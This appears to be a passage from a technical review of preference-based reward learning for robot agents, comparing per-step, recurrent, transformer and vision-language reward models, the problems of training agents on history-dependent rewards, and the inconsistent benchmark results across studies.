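The 97.4% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In the window task, agreement was 98%, but the correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.571. With 100 pairs, this is possible only if the script chose the same side in at least 97 of them. A rule that always chose that side would have done about as well. The labels were probably this one-sided because Liu, Bai and colleagues sorted the recordings into two clusters and built each test pair by taking one segment from each cluster. The model did identify the better cluster, which several of the other models failed to do, but the test provides little evidence about close comparisons within a cluster.

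Agents trained offline on 100 of these labels per task did at least as well on average as agents trained on scripted labels. With a method that first fits a reward model, the average success rate was 71.0% with these labels and 62.9% with scripted ones. Liu, Bai and colleagues suggest that the scripts' rewards don't fully capture the tasks. But the largest gain, from 72.6% to 90.1% on pressing a button, came from changing only 7% of the labels, so part of it may be due to which labels happened to change.

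VLP scores only whole segments, so in this experiment a separate per-step reward model learned from VLP's labels. The agent could therefore learn a preference about the order of events only to the extent that a per-step reward can approximate it.

### General-purpose reward models for robots

A newer line of work trains one reward model for many robots and tasks, often with task progress as the label. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) assume that a successful demonstration advances evenly, so frame 30 of 100 is labeled 0.3. Frozen pretrained encoders process the images and the instruction, and a small transformer learns to predict progress at each frame. If the video doesn't match the instruction, the target is zero.

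Demonstrations contain no failures, so Zhang and colleagues create some by playing part of a video backwards. A robot that reaches for a cup and then moves in reverse appears to drop it, so the target falls. The transformer could also learn to predict the target by counting frames, so only the first frame carries information about its position.

A model can fit most progress labels from the current image alone, even when its input contains the whole video. This holds for rewound videos too, because each frame keeps its original label, whatever came in between. The model needs memory mainly when a demonstration passes through the same scene twice, as in a task with two laps.

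Two models replace the small transformer with a full vision-language model built on Qwen3-VL, which has downloadable weights. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) predicts one score from 1 to 5 for a finished episode. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) predicts progress at every frame and also compares videos.

| | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Qwen3-VL with 4 or 8 billion parameters, image encoder frozen | Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters |
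| Input | Instruction and video of the episode | Instruction and 8 frames per video |
| Source of labels | Mostly automatic, checked by a model; human scores for one dataset | Mostly task progress and automatically built comparisons |
| Training data | 45,072 scored examples | Over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot |
| Result with a real robot | Success on two tasks rose from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80% | Success on one task rose from 20% to 85% |

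RoboReward's automatic labels come from successful videos. A language model generates instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the instruction "place pepper in the shelf" counts as partial progress. Other examples use a video cut short. The human scores come from an existing collection of robot trials.

On a human-checked test set, the 8-billion-parameter version was off by an average of 0.665 points, compared with 0.892 for the same model before this training. Removing all the invented failures from the smaller version's training data raised its error from 0.845 to 1.450. When a person gave the rewards instead, success rates on the two real-robot tasks were 75% and 90%. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 80% and 90% is two successes.

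Robometer inserts an extra token after each frame of the first video and another after the second video. Because attention is causal, the token after a frame can use only that frame and earlier ones, and a head turns it into a progress estimate. The last token can use both videos, and another head uses it to predict which video better fulfils the instruction. Each comparison is between a success and a failure, a right instruction and a wrong one, or a normal video and a rewound one. Comparisons improve the reward only through the layers that the heads share, because the comparison head doesn't produce the reward.

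Liang and colleagues tested this on 976 new trajectories using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. They also measured how closely the predicted reward rose with time in successful videos.

| Version | Correlation with time | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |
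| Enlarged ReWiND network, same training | 0.51 | 0.01 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The correlation with time hardly changes across the first three rows. This correlation is a poor test on its own, because a model that gave higher rewards to later frames whatever they showed would score perfectly.

Liang and colleagues conclude from the last row that a large pretrained model is essential. But the ReWiND network also uses pretrained image and text encoders. It differs from the large model in lacking a pretrained connection between them, in size, and in how much of it is trainable, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

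On the robot task where Robometer raised the success rate to 85%, the rate with RoboReward reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up a different object. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its tau was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward, so both the larger dataset and the training method contributed to Robometer's lead.

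### Frames, tuning and cost

Eight evenly spaced frames from a one-minute video are 8.6 seconds apart. If the robot drops an object and picks it up again within two seconds, the chance that a frame shows it is about 23%. Sixteen frames raise the chance to 50% but double the number of image tokens. Robometer scores the video again at every step and always includes the current frame, so the drop can lower the reward as it happens. A few seconds later, the sampled frames may no longer show the drop, in which case the model cannot penalize it in the final score even if people would.

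*VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) shows motion using less compute by drawing the path of the robot's gripper on the final image, in a colour that changes over time. GPT-4o then compares two such images. Its preferences were roughly 15–20% more accurate than with the final image alone. The line shows a detour but not whether the gripper was holding anything.

The choice of starting model seems to matter more than how much of the encoder is tuned. Liang and colleagues adapted two models to 11,000 trajectories of robot failures and corrections. Tau reached 0.79 with LoRA and 0.80 with full tuning when they started from Robometer, but only 0.07 and 0.10 when they started from the original Qwen3-VL. The models that started from Qwen3-VL had learned that reward rises with time (a correlation of about 0.7) but hardly distinguished good attempts from bad ones.

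Running a large model at every step takes a lot of computation. A transformer needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion per token, compared with about 11,000 per step for the small perceptron that Christiano and colleagues used for robot states. RoboReward avoids most of this computation by scoring each episode once, but the agent then has to learn which steps affected the score.

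Another solution is to use the large model only as a labeller and train a small reward model on its comparisons, as VLP does. Ghosh and colleagues combine this with human labels. They keep the machine's label when the reward model broadly agrees with it, reverse it when the disagreement is extreme, and ask people to label a sample of the cases in between. On simulated manipulation tasks, their method matched earlier ones with as little as half the human labels.

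An image encoder trained on captions can miss small physical differences that decide whether a task succeeds. A gripper one centimetre from a door handle looks almost the same as one holding it, and a caption would describe both as a robot arm at a door, so training on captions does little to teach the encoder to distinguish them. Ghosh and colleagues address this by freezing the encoders and training one extra layer on each. The image layer is trained both on preferences and to help predict the robot's action from two consecutive images, which requires its output to preserve small movements.

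Before collecting preference labels, a designer can gather images taken just before and just after the gripper makes contact, and train a small classifier to tell them apart using the frozen encoder's features. If the classifier fails even with plenty of examples, more preference labels are unlikely to help. The designer can then fine-tune the encoder, or give the reward model the gripper's position and force readings as a separate input.

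## Training an agent on a reward that depends on history

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If it also depends on history, an agent whose input lacks that history learns an average over the possible histories.

In the key task, suppose the agent's input is its position, an episode lasts 100 steps, and each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Going straight to the treasure takes 20 steps and leaves 80 in the zone, for a true return of 0. Fetching the key on the way takes 40 steps and leaves 60 in the zone, for a true return of 60.

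Now suppose the agent had the key during 30% of the steps it has spent in the treasure zone so far. It estimates that each step there is worth 0.3, with or without the key. By that estimate, the direct route is worth 80 × 0.3 = 24 and the detour 18, so the agent skips the key and earns nothing. As it repeats this mistake, its estimate for the zone falls towards 0.

Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove a general version of this result. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns $Q(s,a)$. After each step, it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If every state and action keeps recurring and the long-run averages settle, the table converges to the solution of

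$$Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar P$ gives the average frequencies of the next states. These averages depend on how the agent explored, so a different exploration policy can lead to different values.

Under this equation, such an agent also gets no credit for collecting the key, because the value of a position depends on the positions that can follow it, and having the key doesn't change them. A policy that uses only the position could still solve the task by always passing through the key zone, provided the routes to the key and to the treasure don't cross. An algorithm that learns from the full return of each episode can find this policy, because episodes in which the agent collects the key have higher returns.

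In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) give the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a requested cup and 0 for an unrequested one, minus 0.3 for making either. If the robot's input omits the request and people ask for coffee 20% of the time, making a cup earns −0.1 on average, so the robot never makes one. If they ask 50% of the time, making a cup earns 0.2 on average, so the robot always makes one.

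A designer can accept this averaging, pass the reward model's memory to the agent, or give the agent a memory of its own.

### Scoring a sliding window

Kim and colleagues accept the averaging and train a policy that receives only the current state. They first label every step in the dataset of recorded trajectories. For each step, they feed the Preference Transformer the 100 steps that end there and keep only the reward for the last one. They then train the agent on the labelled data with implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm. Yuan and colleagues used the same procedure in 2026.

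This works if the current state contains most of the information that the reward model gets from earlier steps. For example, the model may use earlier steps to estimate how steady a walking robot is, but the robot's current posture and joint speeds show much of that. The rewards for a given state then vary little, so their average is a good substitute. In the key task, the agent's position reveals nothing about the key, so the average is misleading.

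Before training an agent, a designer can fit a per-step network to the history model's rewards to estimate how much the agent would lose without memory. If the network predicts the rewards almost perfectly, an agent without memory probably loses little. If the error is large, or concentrated in a few decisive steps, the agent may lose much more.

In episodes longer than the window, the reward in the treasure zone falls once the window no longer includes the step where the agent collected the key, although the task has not changed. This fall could reward an agent for leaving the treasure to collect the key again.

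Early in an episode, there are too few steps to fill the window. At step 30, for example, it contains only 30 steps, so the designer has to pass a shorter sequence or fill the empty places with padding that the attention ignores. Short histories also occur in training, because the reward at position 30 of a segment depends on only 30 steps.

But training segments usually start in the middle of an episode, when the agent may already have the key. The model therefore learns an average reward for segments that begin in the treasure zone, and this average is too high at the true start of an episode.

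A step's position in the window can also change its reward. The first 99 steps of an episode are each scored at a different position, and all later steps are scored at the last position. The comparisons constrain only a combination of the rewards at all 100 positions, so the same behaviour may earn a different reward early in an episode than it does later. The first 99 steps make up about 10% of a 1,000-step episode but 66% of a 150-step one. Scoring the same recorded steps with windows of 10, 50 and 100 steps would show how large the effect is.

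Early and colleagues used a recurrent model, which has no window to fill, and reset its memory to a fixed value at the start of each episode. They trained the model on whole episodes, so this value always meant that nothing had happened yet.

### The cost of relabelling

A 100-step window contains 200 tokens, so scoring each of a million recorded steps from its own window means processing 200 million tokens. A recurrent model needs only a million memory updates to score the same steps.

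The transformer also has about 12 times as many parameters as the LSTM, so it needs about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ operations compared with the LSTM's $4.6 \times 10^{11}$, which is more than 2,000 times as many.

In offline training, even the larger figure is manageable. A graphics card that performs $10^{13}$ operations per second would need about two minutes at full efficiency, compared with the hour or so that Kim and colleagues report for training the agent. The amount of computation matters more if the reward model keeps changing. Relabelling a million stored steps after each of 50 updates would require processing 10 billion tokens.

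Much of this computation is redundant, because neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 steps. A causal transformer produces a reward at every position, so the designer could move the window 50 steps at a time and keep only the last 50 rewards. After the first window of an episode, every reward would still be based on at least 51 steps of history, and the number of tokens processed would fall to about 4 million.

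### Passing the reward model's memory to the agent

Early and colleagues placed the reward model between the environment and the agent. After each action, the LSTM updates its memory and computes the reward. The agent then receives that reward, the environment's state and the updated memory, and its learning algorithm needs no changes. In the key task, adding the memory increases the agent's input from two numbers to four.

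The learned reward is now Markovian, even if it is inaccurate, because the current memory, state and action determine both the reward and the next memory.

This procedure assumes that the environment is Markovian. In Early and colleagues' formulation, the hidden state only "spectates": events change it, but it never affects what happens next. Suppose a door opens only if the robot pressed a switch earlier, but the labellers care only about tidiness. The reward model's memory may then omit the switch, and the agent would need another way to remember whether it pressed it.

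Gaon and Brafman use an automaton as the memory. Their method collects histories that did and did not earn a reward, learns an automaton that separates them, and adds the automaton's state to the agent's input. They prove that one version converges to an optimal policy if an automaton can describe the reward, the agent keeps trying every action, and the underlying algorithm converges in ordinary Markovian problems. But the method needs data on which histories earned a reward, and human comparisons don't provide this directly.

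Early and colleagues tested their procedure, again using scripted returns as labels. They compared agents that received the learned reward and memory with agents that received the true reward, some of which also received the true hidden state. The agents that received the true reward without the hidden state performed poorly.

Agents trained with the skip LSTM performed almost as well as those with the true hidden state in the Moving, Key and Charger tasks, and better than them in Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with each of the three LSTM designs earned the maximum 49 points for standing on the pad. But only those trained with the skip LSTM reliably learned to take off and hover afterwards, which earned them up to about 200 points.

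Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier to use than the true hidden state, and that some errors in the learned reward may have helped. The scale of the inputs may be a simpler explanation. In Timer and Lunar Lander, the true hidden state is a count that rises to 100 or 50, while in the other three tasks it never exceeds 1. An LSTM's output always lies between −1 and 1. If the agents received the raw counts, their networks may have had trouble with such large inputs.

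The agent also needs the complete memory, so it is safer to give it the LSTM's cell state as well as its output. The output can be 0 on the way to the treasure even when the cell state records that the agent has the key, and an agent that received only the output could not determine whether it still had to fetch the key.

Once the policy depends on the reward model's memory, the robot has to run the LSTM whenever it acts, even after training. Updating the reward model also becomes harder, because the same history produces a different memory vector after each update. The designer has to recompute the stored memory vectors as well as the rewards, and the policy has to adapt to the new vectors. Early and colleagues avoided this problem by training the reward model once, before the agent.

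### When the only addition is the previous reward

Kim and colleagues also tried giving their agents information about the past, but only the predicted reward for the previous step. The table shows average scores over four maze tasks and four locomotion tasks.

| Reward model | Agent's input | Mazes | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | Current state | 49.35 | 83.72 |
| Preference Transformer | Current state and previous reward | 37.79 | 76.91 |
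| LSTM | Current state | 24.29 | 70.98 |
| LSTM | Current state and previous reward | 19.96 | 51.92 |

With the Preference Transformer, scores fell on seven of the eight tasks. On the other, a hopping task, the score rose from 69 to 80, but the standard deviation between runs was about 30. Kim and colleagues attribute the overall decline to implicit Q-learning, whose settings its developers had tuned for agents without history.

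These results are consistent with those of Early and colleagues, because the previous reward contains much less information than the memory. In the key task, the memory can show at every step whether the agent has the key. The previous reward is 0 everywhere outside the treasure zone, with or without the key, so it can't help the agent decide whether to fetch the key.

The agents in Kim and colleagues' tasks also had less to gain from an extra input, because the simulated robots' states include positions and speeds, while Early and colleagues designed tasks in which the state omits something essential. It may add little for the robots and still make learning harder. It can also mislead an offline agent, because high previous rewards occur mostly in recordings of good behaviour. The policy may then learn to act well only after a high reward, and to copy the poor recordings after a mistake.

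Adding the previous 99 steps to the agent's input would test the Preference Transformer more fairly. Its reward depends only on the last 100 steps, so the added steps would make the reward Markovian. But if a state and action together contain 20 numbers, the agent would have 1,980 more inputs. A recurrent reward model can supply a much smaller summary of the history, which is a practical advantage when the agent needs the memory.

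### Giving the agent its own memory

The agent can also learn its own memory, using a recurrent or transformer policy. It then doesn't need access to the reward model's memory, and it can store facts that affect the environment but not the reward. However, the agent must learn from the rewards what to remember, even though the reward model has already learned much of this from the labels.

Kar and colleagues train the memory and the policy together. At each step, the agent draws a new memory state $S_t$ from a distribution $\nu$, given the previous memory, the previous action and the current observation. It then draws an action from a policy $\phi$ that receives only $S_t$. The gradient of the expected return $J$ is

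$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{t:H}\,\big(\nabla \log \nu(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t) + \nabla \log \phi(A_t \mid S_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $R_{t:H}$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode. The formula treats a change of memory like an action. Suppose the memory is a single bit that changes at random at first. In some episodes it happens to switch to 1 in the key zone and stay there until the agent reaches the treasure. If the policy heads for the treasure more often when the bit is 1, these episodes tend to earn more, so training makes the same memory updates more likely.

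On five history-dependent tasks, this method did better than two baselines that learn a memory of similar size by prediction. Prediction also has theoretical support. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves that values learned from a memory are close to those for the full history if the memory predicts the next observation nearly as well as the full history does. For some tasks, though, the memory has to predict rewards as well as observations. In the key task, the next position depends only on the current position and action, so a memory trained only to predict positions gains nothing by storing the key.

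Kar and colleagues prove that their method approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policy. The leading term of their bound on the average squared gradient scales as $H^{3.5}/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ episodes of length $H$. Doubling the episode length therefore requires 128 times as many episodes for the same guarantee, although real training may need far fewer.

A window of recent observations is a simpler kind of memory. Kara and Yüksel show that Q-learning with such a window can learn a near-optimal policy if the influence of older observations on the belief fades quickly enough. The key task doesn't meet this condition, because the key matters for the rest of the episode.

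Some offline methods also use a sequence model as the agent. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines a Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from earlier states, actions and returns, with ordinary value learning. The motivation is that single-step rewards learned from a limited number of comparisons are often inaccurate.

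### Importance weights the agent never receives

The Preference Transformer has another mismatch between its two stages of training. It weights rewards by importance when fitting the comparisons, but the agent receives them unweighted. In the earlier three-step example, the model predicts that people will prefer segment A, which has a weighted score of 2.4 to B's 0.4. But the unweighted rewards add up to 3 for A and 4 for B, so an agent choosing between them would pick B.

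Multiplying each reward by its weight is difficult. The weights depend on the whole segment, including later steps, so they are not available while the agent is acting. In offline training the later steps are already recorded, but one step can belong to 100 different windows and have a different weight in each. Kim and colleagues leave using these weights in agent training to future work.

The mismatch is harmless if the weights are nearly equal, because the weighted score is then roughly the plain sum divided by the number of steps. A designer can check whether the mismatch matters by predicting held-out comparisons with the plain sums. If accuracy is much lower than with the weighted scores, the agent's rewards don't reflect the labellers' preferences well, even though the full model does.

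The skip LSTM avoids this mismatch because it sums its rewards without weighting them. Yuan and colleagues' model also uses a plain sum, but its router has access to later steps only during reward training, so the same step can get a different reward when the model labels it for the agent.

### Reading the reward from the value function

The objection of Hejna and Sadigh, that a history-dependent reward is inconsistent with a standard algorithm, follows from the equation that the algorithm tries to satisfy:

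$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. If the reward for a state and action varies with the past, the right side has several values and the left side only one.

This objection applies to the sliding window, although the error can be small when the state reveals most of the relevant history. If the environment is Markovian, passing the reward model's full memory to the agent resolves the inconsistency, because $s$ then includes everything the learned reward depends on.

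Hejna and Sadigh's alternative, Inverse Preference Learning, has no separate reward model. For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q$ function, so rearranging the equation gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

If $Q(s,a)$ is 10, the next state's value is 9, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the implied reward is $10 - 8.1 = 1.9$. The method adds up these implied rewards over each segment and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry model. The comparisons therefore train the $Q$ function directly.

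Training alternates between adjusting $Q$ to fit the comparisons and using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to improve $V$, the estimate of what a good policy can achieve from each state. The policy then learns to favour actions whose $Q$ is high compared with $V$.

The loss also includes a penalty on the squared implied rewards. When segments have equal length, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change how they compare, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it raises every $Q$ value by 100. Without the penalty, the $Q$ values can keep growing. In one hopping task, removing the penalty lowered the score from 74 to 10.

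Hejna and Sadigh prove that the method converges to the best policy for the reward that minimises the comparison loss plus the penalty. The proof covers the tabular case, with a separate table entry for every state and action, and assumes that the underlying algorithm converges. In practice, the implied reward keeps changing while the policy learns, which made training less stable on some datasets.

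When each segment is a single action from the same starting state, as in the usual setup for language models, there is no next state, so the reward equals $Q$. Hejna and Sadigh show that one version of their method then becomes direct preference optimization.

Inverse Preference Learning is consistent because its reward is also Markovian. Both $Q$ and $V$ depend only on the current state, so the method has the same difficulty with the key task as a per-step reward model. The same equation would work if $s$ included a memory of the past, but the agent would then have to learn that memory or receive it from another model.

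## Comparing the encoders and testing a reward model before use

Hejna and Sadigh tested Inverse Preference Learning on human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected for the Preference Transformer. As a baseline, they trained an ordinary per-step reward model on the same labels. This baseline did well enough to raise doubts about whether a transformer is worth its extra size, though other studies have reached different conclusions.

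### The transformer's lead and a retuned baseline

Kim and colleagues fitted a per-step network, an LSTM and their transformer to the same human comparisons, then trained agents on each reward model with implicit Q-learning. The table gives averages over four tasks in each group, with eight runs per task. In the maze and locomotion tasks, a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The manipulation scores are success rates in percent.

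| Source of the reward | Mazes | Locomotion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step network | 20.16 | 62.43 | 72.81 |
| LSTM | 24.29 | 70.98 | 68.69 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.35 | 83.72 | 74.66 |
| True reward | 58.79 | 84.37 | 78.56 |

The transformer led in every group, most clearly in the mazes. The labellers, who had all co-written the paper, needed at most ten minutes for most tasks and one to two hours for the others. A few experts who agree about the task probably give cleaner labels than most designers can expect to get.

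Most of the transformer's lead in locomotion came from one task, a hopping robot with recordings from a partly trained agent. The transformer scored 84.5 on that task and the per-step network scored 11.6. Without it, the lead shrinks from 21 points to 4.

Hejna and Sadigh retrained the per-step model on the same labels for the eight locomotion and manipulation tasks. They kept the same network size (two layers of 256 units) and learning rate, but cropped the segments and tuned the number of training steps, since the network underfitted with too few and overfitted with too many.

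In the table, "replay" means recordings from a partly trained agent, and "expert" means a mixture of expert and weaker behaviour. In the last four tasks, people controlled a robot arm that lifted a cube or moved a can.

| Task | Per-step, original | Per-step, retuned | Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 11.6 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 57.8 | 103.0 | 69.0 | 73.6 |
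| Walker, replay | 72.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 73.1 |
| Walker, expert | 108.3 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 107.8 |
| Lift, one skilled operator | 84.8 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 96.8 |
| Lift, six operators | 91.0 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 68.0 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 74.5 |
| Can, six operators | 47.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 56.3 |
| Average | 67.6 | 83.7 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

The retuned network beat the transformer by 4.6 points on average, but again most of the lead came from one task. Without the hopper's expert data, where the transformer's standard deviation was 34 points, the lead is only 0.3 points. The two models are therefore roughly tied on these tasks, although the complete training system has about eight times as many parameters when it uses the transformer.

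The comparison still favours the per-step network, because Hejna and Sadigh used the transformer's published scores and did not retune it. They also left out the mazes, where the transformer's lead was largest.

### The same tasks with crowd labels

*Uni-RLHF* includes the mazes. Yuan, Hao and colleagues compared a per-step network with their own version of the Preference Transformer, using labels from about 100 crowd workers and three runs per task. They trained agents with the offline algorithms implicit Q-learning, conservative Q-learning and TD3+BC. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't contain, and TD3+BC adds imitation of the recorded actions to a standard algorithm.

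| Agent algorithm | Reward model | Locomotion | Mazes | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | Per-step | 73.29 | 55.94 | 49.33 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Transformer | 69.09 | 56.12 | 54.08 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Per-step | 50.14 | 37.06 | 40.20 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Transformer | 55.65 | 50.14 | 42.22 |
| TD3+BC | Per-step | 51.86 | 23.75 | 1.83 |
| TD3+BC | Transformer | 71.76 | 25.43 | 5.62 |

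With implicit Q-learning, the transformer did worse on locomotion and tied in the mazes, but it led in every group of tasks with the other two algorithms. Yuan, Hao and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, especially when rewards are sparse.

The hopper's replay data again had a large effect. With implicit Q-learning, the per-step network scored 87.1 there and the transformer 22.7, the reverse of the earlier result. Without that task, the transformer led on locomotion by 3.3 points. With conservative Q-learning, the per-step network scored 1.8 on the task and the transformer 53.0, and without it the two models tied at about 56. The transformer's lead was broader with TD3+BC, where it scored higher on seven of the nine locomotion tasks.

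The maze results help fill the gap that Hejna and Sadigh left. On the four mazes that Kim and colleagues used, with the same agent algorithm, the per-step network averaged 51.7, more than twice its original 20.2, and the transformer averaged 51.1, close to its original 49.4. A per-step reward can evidently be good enough for these mazes.

### A new lead in 2026

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan and colleagues again found a large advantage for models with memory. They trained every agent with implicit Q-learning and averaged the results over five runs. The locomotion and maze labels came from the *Uni-RLHF* collection, and ten people labelled the manipulation tasks. The last column gives the per-step scores from *Uni-RLHF* for the same tasks and agent algorithm.

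| Task | Per-step | Per-step with label filter | PrefMMT | PrefMoE | Per-step in *Uni-RLHF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, expert | 69.9 | 70.1 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 91.0 |
| Half-cheetah, replay | 35.0 | 42.4 | 47.0 | 56.3 | 38.0 |
| Walker, expert | 96.4 | 96.5 | 107.2 | 108.4 | 109.4 |
| Walker, replay | 68.3 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 67.0 | 77.3 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 94.3 |
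| Hopper, replay | 27.5 | 44.8 | 78.6 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Large maze | 6.4 | 10.4 | 36.8 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| Medium maze | 44.8 | 51.2 | 60.4 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Press a button | 66.4 | 63.8 | 78.6 | 81.4 | – |
| Open a door | 64.7 | 68.6 | 80.8 | 74.7 | – |
| Close a drawer | 60.3 | 63.1 | 74.8 | 78.5 | – |
| Close a window | 75.4 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 73.8 | – |
| Sweep an object into place | 46.7 | 44.2 | 58.2 | 64.5 | – |

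PrefMoE had the best score on 11 of the 13 tasks in the study. PrefMMT scored higher on opening the door, and the plain per-step network scored slightly higher on closing the window. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people hardly disagree about how to close a window, so there is little for several experts to learn.

The paper has two small inconsistencies. Its text puts PrefMMT ahead in the medium maze, but its table shows PrefMoE ahead. It also reports PrefMoE's average locomotion score as 84.3, although the six scores average 83.5.

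The last column shows a larger problem. Two laboratories' versions of the simplest model differ by about as much as the reported benefit of the most complex one. On the eight shared tasks, the per-step network from *Uni-RLHF* averaged 76.2, almost the same as PrefMoE's 76.4, and scored higher on six of them. The per-step network in *PrefMoE* averaged only 51.9.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the difference comes from how each laboratory trains its agents. On the four locomotion tasks that *Uni-RLHF* shares with Kim and colleagues, agents trained on the true reward averaged 99.7 in *Uni-RLHF* and 84.4 in the earlier study. The high hopper scores in *Uni-RLHF* may therefore be partly due to better agent training. This explanation doesn't work for the mazes, where agents trained on the true reward averaged slightly less in *Uni-RLHF* (52.9) than in the earlier study (58.8).

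The hopper's replay score was 87.1 in *Uni-RLHF* and 27.5 in *PrefMoE*. Both studies took their labels from the same collection, so the labels can't explain the difference. *Uni-RLHF* averaged three networks and limited their outputs with a tanh, but the filtered baseline in *PrefMoE* was also an ensemble of three networks with a tanh, and it scored only 44.8.

Another possible cause is the way each study rescaled its rewards. The comparisons don't determine what constant to add to every reward. A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so if that constant is too low, the agent can get a higher return by falling early. Kim and colleagues rescaled their rewards using the returns of the best and worst recorded trajectories. A designer who compares encoders should use the same rescaling rule for all of them, and should also train an agent on the true reward if there is one.

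The largest differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On the hopper's replay data, the per-step score rose from 11.6 (eight runs) to 70.2 (five runs) after retuning, an increase of about three standard errors. But all the runs usually share one set of comparisons, so the spread between them doesn't include the variation that would come from collecting a different set.

Hejna and Sadigh also trained per-step models on scripted comparisons for a task in which a robot slides a plate. The success rate was 57% with 1,000 comparisons, 24% with 2,000 and 55% with 4,000. They suggest this is because some random sets of comparisons are easier to learn from than others. Fitting every encoder to each of several random sets would show how much one encoder's lead over another depends on the set used.

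Changing the source of the labels can also change how the encoders rank. When Kim and colleagues used scripted labels, the LSTM had the highest locomotion average, 85.6, compared with 80.1 for the transformer and 79.6 for the per-step network.

All the agent scores in these tables use the benchmark's own measure of success, even when the reward model learned from human preferences. If people care about something the benchmark leaves out, such as a steady gait, a reward model that fits their preferences better could produce an agent with a lower score.

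### Accurate on comparisons, wrong about the task

A reward model can predict new comparisons well and still train a bad agent. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this with per-step networks and scripted labels. The researchers recorded an expert policy with different amounts of added noise to get behaviour of varying quality. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, and its input contained everything the true reward required.

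| Simulated task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres, positive in front and negative behind. The correct reward for position is $-|d|$, but $-d$ gives the same values whenever the spoon is in front. If the spoon is 5 cm behind the mouth, $-|d|$ is −5 and $-d$ is +5. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

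This is called causal confusion, where the model rewards something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the data. In the reaching task, the true reward depended on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the network also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. The agent learned to fold its arm and spin. Tien and colleagues found that removing these extra inputs greatly improved the agent, and that its performance worsened almost steadily as they left more of them in.

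A network with memory has more opportunities to make such mistakes because it also receives inputs from many earlier steps. For instance, if the skilled operators in a dataset tend to pause before moving, the network may learn to reward the pause. Tien and colleagues did not test networks with memory, so their results don't show how much memory increases the risk.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "because it picks up the large box", to give the model better evidence about causes. Its simulated scenes had two cubes, and the robot had to handle the larger one. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the colours were swapped for the test.

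The method encodes the behaviour as a vector $\phi$ and the reason as a vector $\psi$. It then separates the part of $\phi$ that points in the direction of the reason,

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi,$$

and trains the model to explain the preference mainly through that part. Under such shifts between training and test, its accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines.

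Chen et al. (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, use the model's uncertainty to choose new comparisons. They also use transitivity, the assumption that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C.

### Many rewards, the same comparisons

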